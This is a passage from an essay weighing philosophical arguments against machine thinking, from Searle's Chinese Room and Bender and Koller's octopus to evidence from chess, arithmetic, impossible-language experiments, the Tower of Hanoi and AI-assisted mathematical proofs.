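
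Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds. A win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence after a hundred rounds, but a few extremely lucky players bring the expected average to about £13,150.

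The link with machine learning is that training also relies on an average. It adjusts a network *f* to make its mean error on the training examples small:

(1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *ℓ* measures how far the network's answer to the input *x*ᵢ is from the right answer *y*ᵢ. A small mean error is good evidence about new cases if they come from the same distribution as the examples. If the world has changed, it guarantees nothing. A program that learned to forecast a restaurant's takings from data up to 2019 would have failed badly in the spring of 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment always produce new cases of this kind, so nobody can ever collect an adequate sample.

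But some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. If someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and a coin that lands tails 90 per cent of the time, then tosses it forever, the process is non-ergodic. The long-run share of heads will be either 90 or 10 per cent, while the average over both coins is 50 per cent. After seventeen heads in twenty tosses, the odds are more than 20 trillion to one that the first coin was picked. Peters's gamble is also easy to learn, because anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out both factors and estimate how often each occurs.

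Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this objection. They say that the gamble is only an illustration, and that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to model. But then their argument depends on the absence of such patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. Language, for example, is full of recurrent patterns. Words must keep roughly the same meanings from one conversation to the next, even as the speakers' intentions change, for people to understand each other.

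Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will not cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, so most twenty-word sentences that users type are new, and language models usually respond to them sensibly. To be true, the prediction would have to concern some deeper kind of novelty, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to say how to recognise that novelty before anyone could test the prediction.

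### Rapaport's criticism

The argument also moves from "we have no model" to "there can be no model", so Rapaport thinks it shows only a practical impossibility. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, he calls the first claim the "Epistemic Cannot" and the second the "Logical Cannot".

Landgrebe and Smith say they mean "impossible" in the strict mathematical sense, and they give the proof about the halting problem as an example. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They argue instead that success would require a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as ruling out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof.

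Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much. They write that self-driving cars would need a level of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport suggests that the important question is whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that a model that included everything would be useless to anyone who had to act in time. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can reach the Moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

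Rapaport's reply defeats the claim of mathematical impossibility, but not the weaker prediction that nobody will ever find a good enough model. The performance of trained systems could be evidence for or against that prediction.

### How brains cope

Like the objection to simulating a brain, the argument about learning may prove too much. A person's experience is also a limited sample of the past, so if such a sample kept a learner from dealing with new situations, people could not deal with them either. Landgrebe and Smith say that people can. They write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. Since they are materialists, they cannot attribute this ability to an immaterial mind.

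Their position is consistent because it distinguishes brains from computers. On their view, a computer can only execute a mathematical model, while a brain is itself a complex system and does not need a model, just as a river flows to the sea without solving equations.

The difference supports the argument less than it seems to, because a program does not need a model of everything it deals with. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather that no meteorologist could have predicted a month ahead, because it only has to measure the temperature and turn the heating on or off. A program that learns as it runs can respond to change in far more elaborate ways, and nobody has to write equations for its surroundings in advance. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program could match the brain's way of responding. They do not claim this, since they accept that the dynamics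 of a complex system may be computable once somebody knows them.

Their remaining claim is that nobody will ever obtain such a program. They add that much of human intelligence is practical know-how that operates below consciousness, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Written text contains little of what a cyclist's muscles do, but children learn to ride without such a data set, by trying and correcting themselves. A robot with sensors can record its own attempts.

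## Understanding, meaning, originality and consciousness

Most of the arguments so far are predictions that machines will fail at something. Other critics instead deny that a machine would understand a poem, even if it answered every question about it well. The argument about simulating brains does not refute them, because its last premise is that whatever produces the performance performs X, and they reject that premise when X is understanding.

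This position is hard to test by looking at a program's performance. Suppose two people watch a program translate Chinese contracts, and one says it understands Chinese while the other says it only seems to. If both expect the same quality of translation for contracts not yet written, no translation will show which of them is right. They may still disagree about something real, but an engineer could build the program without taking a side.

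### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story. They held what Searle called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program has a mind.

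Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines being locked in a room full of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He follows rules, written in English, for which characters to hand out in response to those passed in. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. To the people outside, the characters they pass in are questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

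In a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, he set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A program consists entirely of formal rules, which deal with symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind.

Searle calls the third step a conceptual truth, but it is the step his opponents dispute. Although a program on paper is purely formal, a running program is also a physical process with causes and effects. The dispute is about whether such a process can have content.

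Searle accepted that some machines can understand. He thought that brains are machines, that an artificial brain with nerve cells like ours could think, and that some quite different chemistry might also work. He denied only that running a certain program is enough by itself for understanding. In his Chinese Room argument, he allowed the program to give perfect answers, so the argument sets no limit on what a computer can do.

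### The system, the robot and the water pipes

According to the systems reply, the man is part of a system that includes the rule book and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we might have to say that stomachs understand, because we can describe digestion as information processing too.

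The comparison with stomachs is weak because stomachs don't answer questions. The point about memorising is better, but it assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding that went on inside him. People are unaware of much of what their brains do. For example, the brain judges the distance of a cup from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes, though few people could do the geometry. The man could therefore be wrong when he honestly denies understanding Chinese, though this doesn't show that a memorised program would understand it.

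Scale is another reason to be careful with the story. If a language model has a trillion weights and uses each one once to produce the next piece of text, a man doing one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years for each piece. Few people can picture such a process well enough for their intuitions about it to be strong evidence, though Searle could fairly say that speed is irrelevant to the principle.

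Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle thought they were conceding that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he handles come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know that, so he still can't tell what any of them means. However, no cell in the visual part of the brain knows that its signals come from the eyes, either. If a component's ignorance showed that the robot understands nothing, it would also show that people understand nothing.

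The brain-simulator reply is closest to the argument from physics. In this reply, the program copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to the connections between nerve cells. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He said the pipes copy the pattern of the signals but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

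### What the brain's causal powers explain

Searle appeals to the brain's causal powers to explain how people can understand when programs cannot. He sees understanding as a biological product, like milk or the sugar that plants make, and simulating photosynthesis doesn't produce sugar. He can therefore be a materialist and still hold that two systems with the same program may differ in whether they understand.

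But he does not say which features of nerve cells have this power, or why chips should lack it. As he says himself, his principle that anything with a mind needs powers equal to the brain's is trivial, like the principle that any engine that moves a car as fast as a petrol engine must be powerful enough to do so.

He is also inconsistent about what would count as evidence of a mind. He writes that if we concluded that visiting Martians had minds, and then found only green slime in their heads, we should accept that the slime has the necessary powers. Our evidence about the Martians would presumably come largely from their behaviour. But he says we should stop attributing a mind to a robot once we can explain its behaviour without one, especially if we know it runs a program. A complete neuroscience might explain everything people say by the firing of their nerve cells, and the same rule would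 then require us to stop attributing minds to people.

### Storms and sums

Searle thought that his opponents confused simulation with duplication, and wrote that "no simulation by itself ever constitutes duplication". A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down, so he saw no reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything.

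Calculation is a counterexample. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator and somebody enters 3 + 4, the display shows 7, which is a real answer. Likewise, a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A storm has to move air and water, but a sum only has to relate numbers correctly, which a simulation can do. The storm analogy therefore can't show that simulated understanding is fake unless we already know that understanding is more like a storm than like a sum.

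A defender could deny that computers really add. Searle says that a computer that prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view on which a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. But this is again a claim about what underlies the performance. Searle himself wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities", so he did not deny that machines perform the function of adding.

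Searle later went further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, arguing that nothing is a computer in itself, because physical states count as symbols only when somebody treats them as symbols. On the standard definition, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. Unlike a working computer, though, the wall would be useless to anyone who fixed in advance how to read it and then tried to type a letter. Searle accepted that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he still thought that symbols depend on an observer. Even if he is right, this applies equally to a calculator and a simulation of one, so it gives no reason to think that only the calculator really adds.

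### Block's machine

The opposite view, that understanding is only a matter of behaving in the right way, also faces a hard case. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example is a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a vast table of sensible conversations, like the finite table described earlier. It can respond to a joke or a sad story as aptly as a person, but it does so only by finding the matching row and printing the reply stored there.

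Few people want to say that this machine understands jokes. Those who identify understanding with behaviour seem to have to say so, because the machine behaves as well as a person until its table runs out. They could attribute the intelligence in the replies to whoever wrote the table, but that would explain the replies by their history and so give up the idea that behaviour is all that matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence is a matter of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

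The example is a much weaker objection to the view that some program could understand. A supporter of that view can agree with Block that the process matters and say that the table uses the wrong one. The table stores every reply separately, so if a city's name changed, somebody would have to correct an astronomical number of rows. A person learns the new name once and uses it in any conversation, and a program could do the same. Any real machine that converses well must use some such compact method, and researchers can examine the machine to find out what that method is.

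### The octopus

Searle's argument covers every program, however it came about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower claim about language models, which is that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

which pairs each expression *e* in *E* with the communicative intents *i* in *I* that it can serve to convey. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. An intent concerns something outside language, like the window that a speaker wants somebody to open. A learner that sees only expressions therefore sees one side of every pair.

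Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus will fail here, because it cannot connect the words to bears and sticks.

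Unlike Searle, they predicted a failure. They tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Guerzhoy separates their prediction about behaviour, which he classifies as a claim about what models can learn, from their conceptual claim that form alone never yields meaning. The prediction has held up poorly for simple arithmetic, as the second section described, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. However, these chatbots are not a clean test of learning from form alone, because their training usually includes people's ratings of their answers, and often pictures.

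The conceptual claim could still be true after any success of this kind. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the claim alone implies no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller similarly accept that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, that might just show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

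Bender and Koller accept that if the training data include something besides form, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded, a system can conceivably learn as much of the meaning as those data represent. Their claim therefore does not cover computers or neural networks in general. It also does not imply that people can't learn meaning, because children don't learn from form alone. Bender and Koller cite evidence that toddlers learn words best when an adult names what the child is already attending to, and that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accuses critics of language models of dualism, but the charge does not fit Bender and Koller, since they accept that a system could learn meaning from data such as photographs.

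### Can text supply what the octopus lacks?

Some philosophers reply that words can refer to things their user has never perceived. A schoolchild who writes "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words in a model's training text have histories of this kind, which may be enough for the model's words to refer too. But *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even an n-gram model can produce meaningful words in this derivative way. If so, the fact that a system's words refer does not show that the system understands anything.

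Others reply that the structure of text reflects the structure of the world. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), researchers can map the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words onto those that vision models use for images, and then find the right visual concept from the text alone. This suggests that the octopus would have learned a good deal about how coconuts, ropes and nails relate to one another. Bender and Koller could answer that someone still has to connect the two sets of numbers, but a learner that needs only that connection is much closer to meaning than their story implies.

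Text can also contain evidence about its own meaning. Programmers write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a perfect learner could work out if it could check any such statement. If an expression's value never depends on where it appears, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and use that string's position to represent the value. "2+6" and "5+3" then get the same number because they have the same value.

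This can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. Each test shows whether some number *n* is less than *M*. After a million positive results, *M* might be infinite or slightly larger than the largest number tested. No finite set of tests can rule out every finite value, so the learner cannot always determine the meaning exactly. A human programmer with the same tests would have the same problem. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language.

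The newest result of this kind has the same feature. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure how uncertain a speaker's meaning *M* remains once a listener knows the utterance *U* but not the context *C*:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second is the uncertainty that context removes. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns. Suppose "have chewing gum?" is equally likely to be about "you" or "her", and the scene makes clear which. Then the first term is zero and the second is one bit. A listener who has only the words will guess right half the time, no matter how much text they have read.

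Cheng and Cotterell tested six models on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a missing pronoun. Their theorem limited accuracy in identifying the pronoun to about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun when there was one and guessed "I" otherwise, reached 85 per cent, and the models did little better. But the theorem applies to every listener, including a person who reads one subtitle without seeing the programme. Their definition of context also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot can usually read. They have shown that a single utterance often carries too little information, not that machines use it worse than people do.

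How much the octopus lacks also depends on the definition of meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but present it differently, which the logician Gottlob Frege called a difference in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that language models arguably capture something like sense, even if they cannot capture meaning as reference.

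### Originality

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim that no such machine could produce certain outputs. One can also read it as a claim about who deserves credit for what the machine produces.

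Turing replied to two versions of this objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new, and he answered that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught or follow from well-known general principles. The other is that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what to expect. He thought that people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, but a programmer, for example, can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will print.

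Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the creative act was his own and the machine deserved no credit. He replied that being surprised takes the same creative act whether the cause is a machine, a person or a book.

People can check whether a product is new by comparing it with what existed before, and by that standard AI systems have produced new mathematics. It is harder to say whether the machine is the product's true origin. If a work is unoriginal whenever its maker's abilities came from somewhere else, then no human work is original, since people owe their abilities to genes, parents and teachers. A critic could set a lower standard, such as requiring the maker to contribute something its teachers did not know. But a trained machine may meet that standard, because its developers know how to make it learn without knowing what it will find.

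### "It is only predicting the next word"

The description of language models as only predicting the next word is roughly accurate, at least for the first stage of training. People often infer from it that the models cannot reason, but this does not follow. To reliably predict what comes after "17 × 24 =", or the same problem with any other pair of numbers, a system must somehow multiply correctly. The transformers described in the third section also produce one symbol at a time, and they can imitate Turing machines.

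*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) calls this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It consists of describing a system in simple, unflattering terms and concluding that it can't have some mental capacity. One could argue in the same way that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Scott Aaronson says that people who call a language model "just" a next-word predictor rarely ask what they are themselves, and that one could call a person "just" a bundle of nerve cells.

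The word "only" is also questionable. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to improve it for play. Language models likewise begin as next-word predictors, and developers then train them further to give helpful answers. They also argue that calling a model a next-word predictor explains little. If one model is good at baseball questions and another at baking advice, next-word prediction can't explain the difference, because both models do it.

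Still, a mechanism does sometimes limit what a system can do. A piano cannot make a note swell after the hammer has struck, or play a pitch between two neighbouring keys. An n-gram model cannot add numbers of every length. Millière and Buckner accept such arguments if there is evidence that the mechanism rules out the capacity. The n-gram proof provides this evidence by showing what information the model never receives.

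*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) comes closest to doing this for next-word training. The task is to find a route on a map where several paths lead out from a centre and one ends at the destination. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path reaches the destination. In ordinary training, the network sees the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. It can therefore learn to follow a path it is already on, but it gets too little help with the first step and ends up guessing.

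The paper attributes the failure to the training method, not the transformer design. The same kind of network can learn the task when it has to give the route backwards from the destination, because each step is then easy to find. The result shows a limit of one training method on one kind of problem. To conclude from it that language models cannot reason, one would have to show that every kind of reasoning has this structure and that no other training method or order of steps avoids the difficulty.

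### Consciousness

A functional argument shows at most that a machine can do what a person does. Whether the machine has conscious experience is a separate question, because nobody has shown that a description of inputs and outputs can answer it. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone else thinks is to be that person. His reply is a good reason not to demand certainty about machines when we don't demand it about people, but it doesn't show that a machine that writes sonnets feels anything.

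*The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends machine consciousness by pointing to similarities with the brain. It argues that a system trained to predict human text will eventually learn the process by which the brain's language networks generate it, and cites evidence that brains and language models share some computational mechanisms. Even if that is right, the shared mechanisms might produce speech without producing experience.

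Jewish Journal's *What Is AI Thinking* argues that there is no scientific reason to believe that sophisticated computation produces consciousness. The article would sooner look for consciousness in a moth than in Amazon's Alexa, but admits that this is only an intuition. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that today's machines are conscious, but it does not prove that no machine could ever be.

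## What failures and successes so far can show

People often say that a machine will never do something because no machine has done it yet. Turing thought that most impossibility claims came from this kind of reasoning, which he called "scientific induction". A burnt child who fears fire reasons the same way, he wrote, usually without being aware of it. The method works only if the sample is large and varied. Turing gave the example of English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

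The machines that people had seen by 1950 were also a poor sample. Nearly all of them did a single job and could store very little. Turing thought that criticizing a machine for its lack of variety was just a way of saying that it lacked storage, and he noted that until recently even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare. The Manchester computer could hold about 165,000 binary digits. The largest version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has 1.5 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about 145,000 times as much storage.

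### How much a failure counts

Suppose people have tried to get a machine to do X twenty times, and every attempt has failed. Twenty failures were certain if X is impossible, but if X is merely hard, and each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of failing, their probability is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The failures are therefore about 1.5 times as likely if X is impossible as if it is merely hard. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of impossibility at about 60 per cent.

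More failures make a stronger case, but how much stronger depends on how hard the task would be if it were possible.

| Share of attempts that fail if X is possible | Odds for impossibility after 20 failures | After 100 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 38,000 to 1 | More than 10^45 to 1 |
| 98% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | About 600 million to 1 |
| 99.9% | 1.02 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

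These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but in AI they rarely are. If twenty laboratories train the same design on much the same text, they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, all twenty succeed if the design is good enough, which has a 2 per cent chance, and all twenty fail if it isn't. The twenty failures then count as one, and the odds are only 1.02 to 1. Old failures count for even less, because an attempt on a computer with too little memory would have failed whether or not X was possible.

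Repeated failure can still be good evidence that something is impossible, as it was for perpetual motion machines, but in that case physicists also found laws that explain the failures. Nobody has found a comparable law about machines and thinking.

A single success counts for far more than any number of failures, because one machine that performs the function refutes the claim that none can. But it is hard to be sure that the machine performed the function and not something that merely looks like it.

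### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus answered such forecasts in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program co-written by Simon. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus himself. His critics enjoyed this, but he had been describing the programs of the time and had not said that no program could ever play well.

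Dreyfus's more general argument was that good players see at once which part of the board matters, while programs have to count out possible moves, whose number grows exponentially with each move ahead. He expected this growth to hold programs back. In May 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, counting out as many as 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but computers could win without playing that way.

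Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program whose neural network learned by playing against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The network picked out the promising moves, which is roughly what Dreyfus had said the programs of his day could not do.

### Sums

Bender and Koller's 2020 prediction that no language model trained only on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals" failed even faster. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, more than a month before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference. After seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 was a fair test of the prediction because it had learned only from text, unlike today's chatbots, which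 also have other kinds of training.

GPT-3 got only about 9 per cent of five-digit additions right. Someone who saw that result could have claimed that language models would never add long numbers. That claim would have been wrong, because models that write out their steps or use a calculator can now add them.

### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", meaning possible and impossible human languages. Chomsky said in an interview that this defect "can't be modified". Some linguists hold that people could not naturally acquire a language whose grammar depended on, say, counting words. If language models made no such distinction, they should learn that kind of language as easily as English.

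Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by making impossible languages out of English. In some they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in others they reversed part or all of it. In the subtlest, they put a marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each language five times, with different random starting points.

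They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely pieces of text. The models trained on ordinary English reached lower perplexities than those trained on shuffled versions. The gap was smaller for reversed sentences and very small for the counting rules. A closer test of the counting rules measured how well each model predicted the marker. The models learned to predict it in the right place, but not as well as when it came directly after the verb.

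The largest of these differences, the high perplexity on words in random order, is little evidence that a model learns natural languages more easily, because no learner can predict random order. The counting rules are a better test, and there GPT-2 did only slightly better on the natural pattern. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a reply from the other side, points out that models learned several of the impossible languages easily. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that nobody has explained why some of these languages should count as more impossible than others.

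The ranking seems to be reproducible. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found the same order of difficulty among the shuffled languages with a tenth of the training data. But the ranking may not hold for other network designs. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which recurrent networks easily learned to match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversing sentences made learning much harder for GPT-2 but hardly affected a recurrent network, though they trained each model only once per language.

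Chomsky's claim is false as he stated it, because at least one language model learns some impossible languages less well than English. A weaker claim, that language models' preferences poorly match those of human learners, could still be true.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A more recent argument from failure is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested models that write long chains of thought on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The models did well with few discs, but by about ten they almost never succeeded. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although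 they had room for more. Giving them the correct method in the prompt hardly helped.

Landgrebe and Smith cite this paper as evidence that machines cannot cope with text unlike their training material. But occasional slips would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will finish five discs without a mistake in 73 per cent of attempts, seven discs in 28 per cent and ten discs in about 0.003 per cent. People reciting a thousand moves would also make slips.

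In a reply, Alex Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also found that several models could write a correct program to solve the fifteen-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen had begun the reply partly as a joke and later acknowledged mistakes in it. He was right about the unsolvable puzzles. The limit on length explains less, since the models had room to write out a thousand moves. Neither length nor accumulated slips explains why one model that could solve the five-disc puzzle failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven moves.

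Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small language model for one move at a time, had several copies vote on each move, and supplied the strategy themselves. Their result shows that the collapse at ten discs was not a limit on systems built from language models, though it doesn't show that a model can find the strategy or keep going without help.

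### New mathematics

Turing's list of things people said machines would never do ended with "do something really new." Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because mathematicians keep track of which problems are open, and a computer can check a finished proof.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later the same day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. The problem dates from the 1970s and compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* grid both have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes about *n*³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^*n*. Anthropic's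 proof shows that computing the permanent by addition and multiplication takes at least about

exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps, for some constant *c* > 0. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, so no shortcut like the determinant's exists. (The result excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.) Both proofs end with a diagonal argument, the same device that Lucas and Penrose used to argue that minds surpass machines.

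On the same day, three computer scientists posted a method for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. It is the first such method that is guaranteed to take time proportional to the network's size without relying on random choices. The scientists wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. Up to a million, for instance, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498.

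The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. This proof is evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot take part in long, exact reasoning.

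Reviewers sometimes have to check more than whether a proof is valid. A committee of five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a foundational result about the theory behind the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show this, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

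If "new" means that nobody had done it before, machines have now done something new. One objection is that the word might also require the machine to have worked without human guidance. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a machine working together. The network algorithm is better evidence about what a machine contributes by itself, since its authors describe their own role as checking,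 simplifying and clarifying.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs are not. Mathematicians do want to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and 17 million lines of code don't show them why. But this is an objection to calling the result a proof, not to the claim that the code establishes the hypothesis, which no person had done in 167 years.

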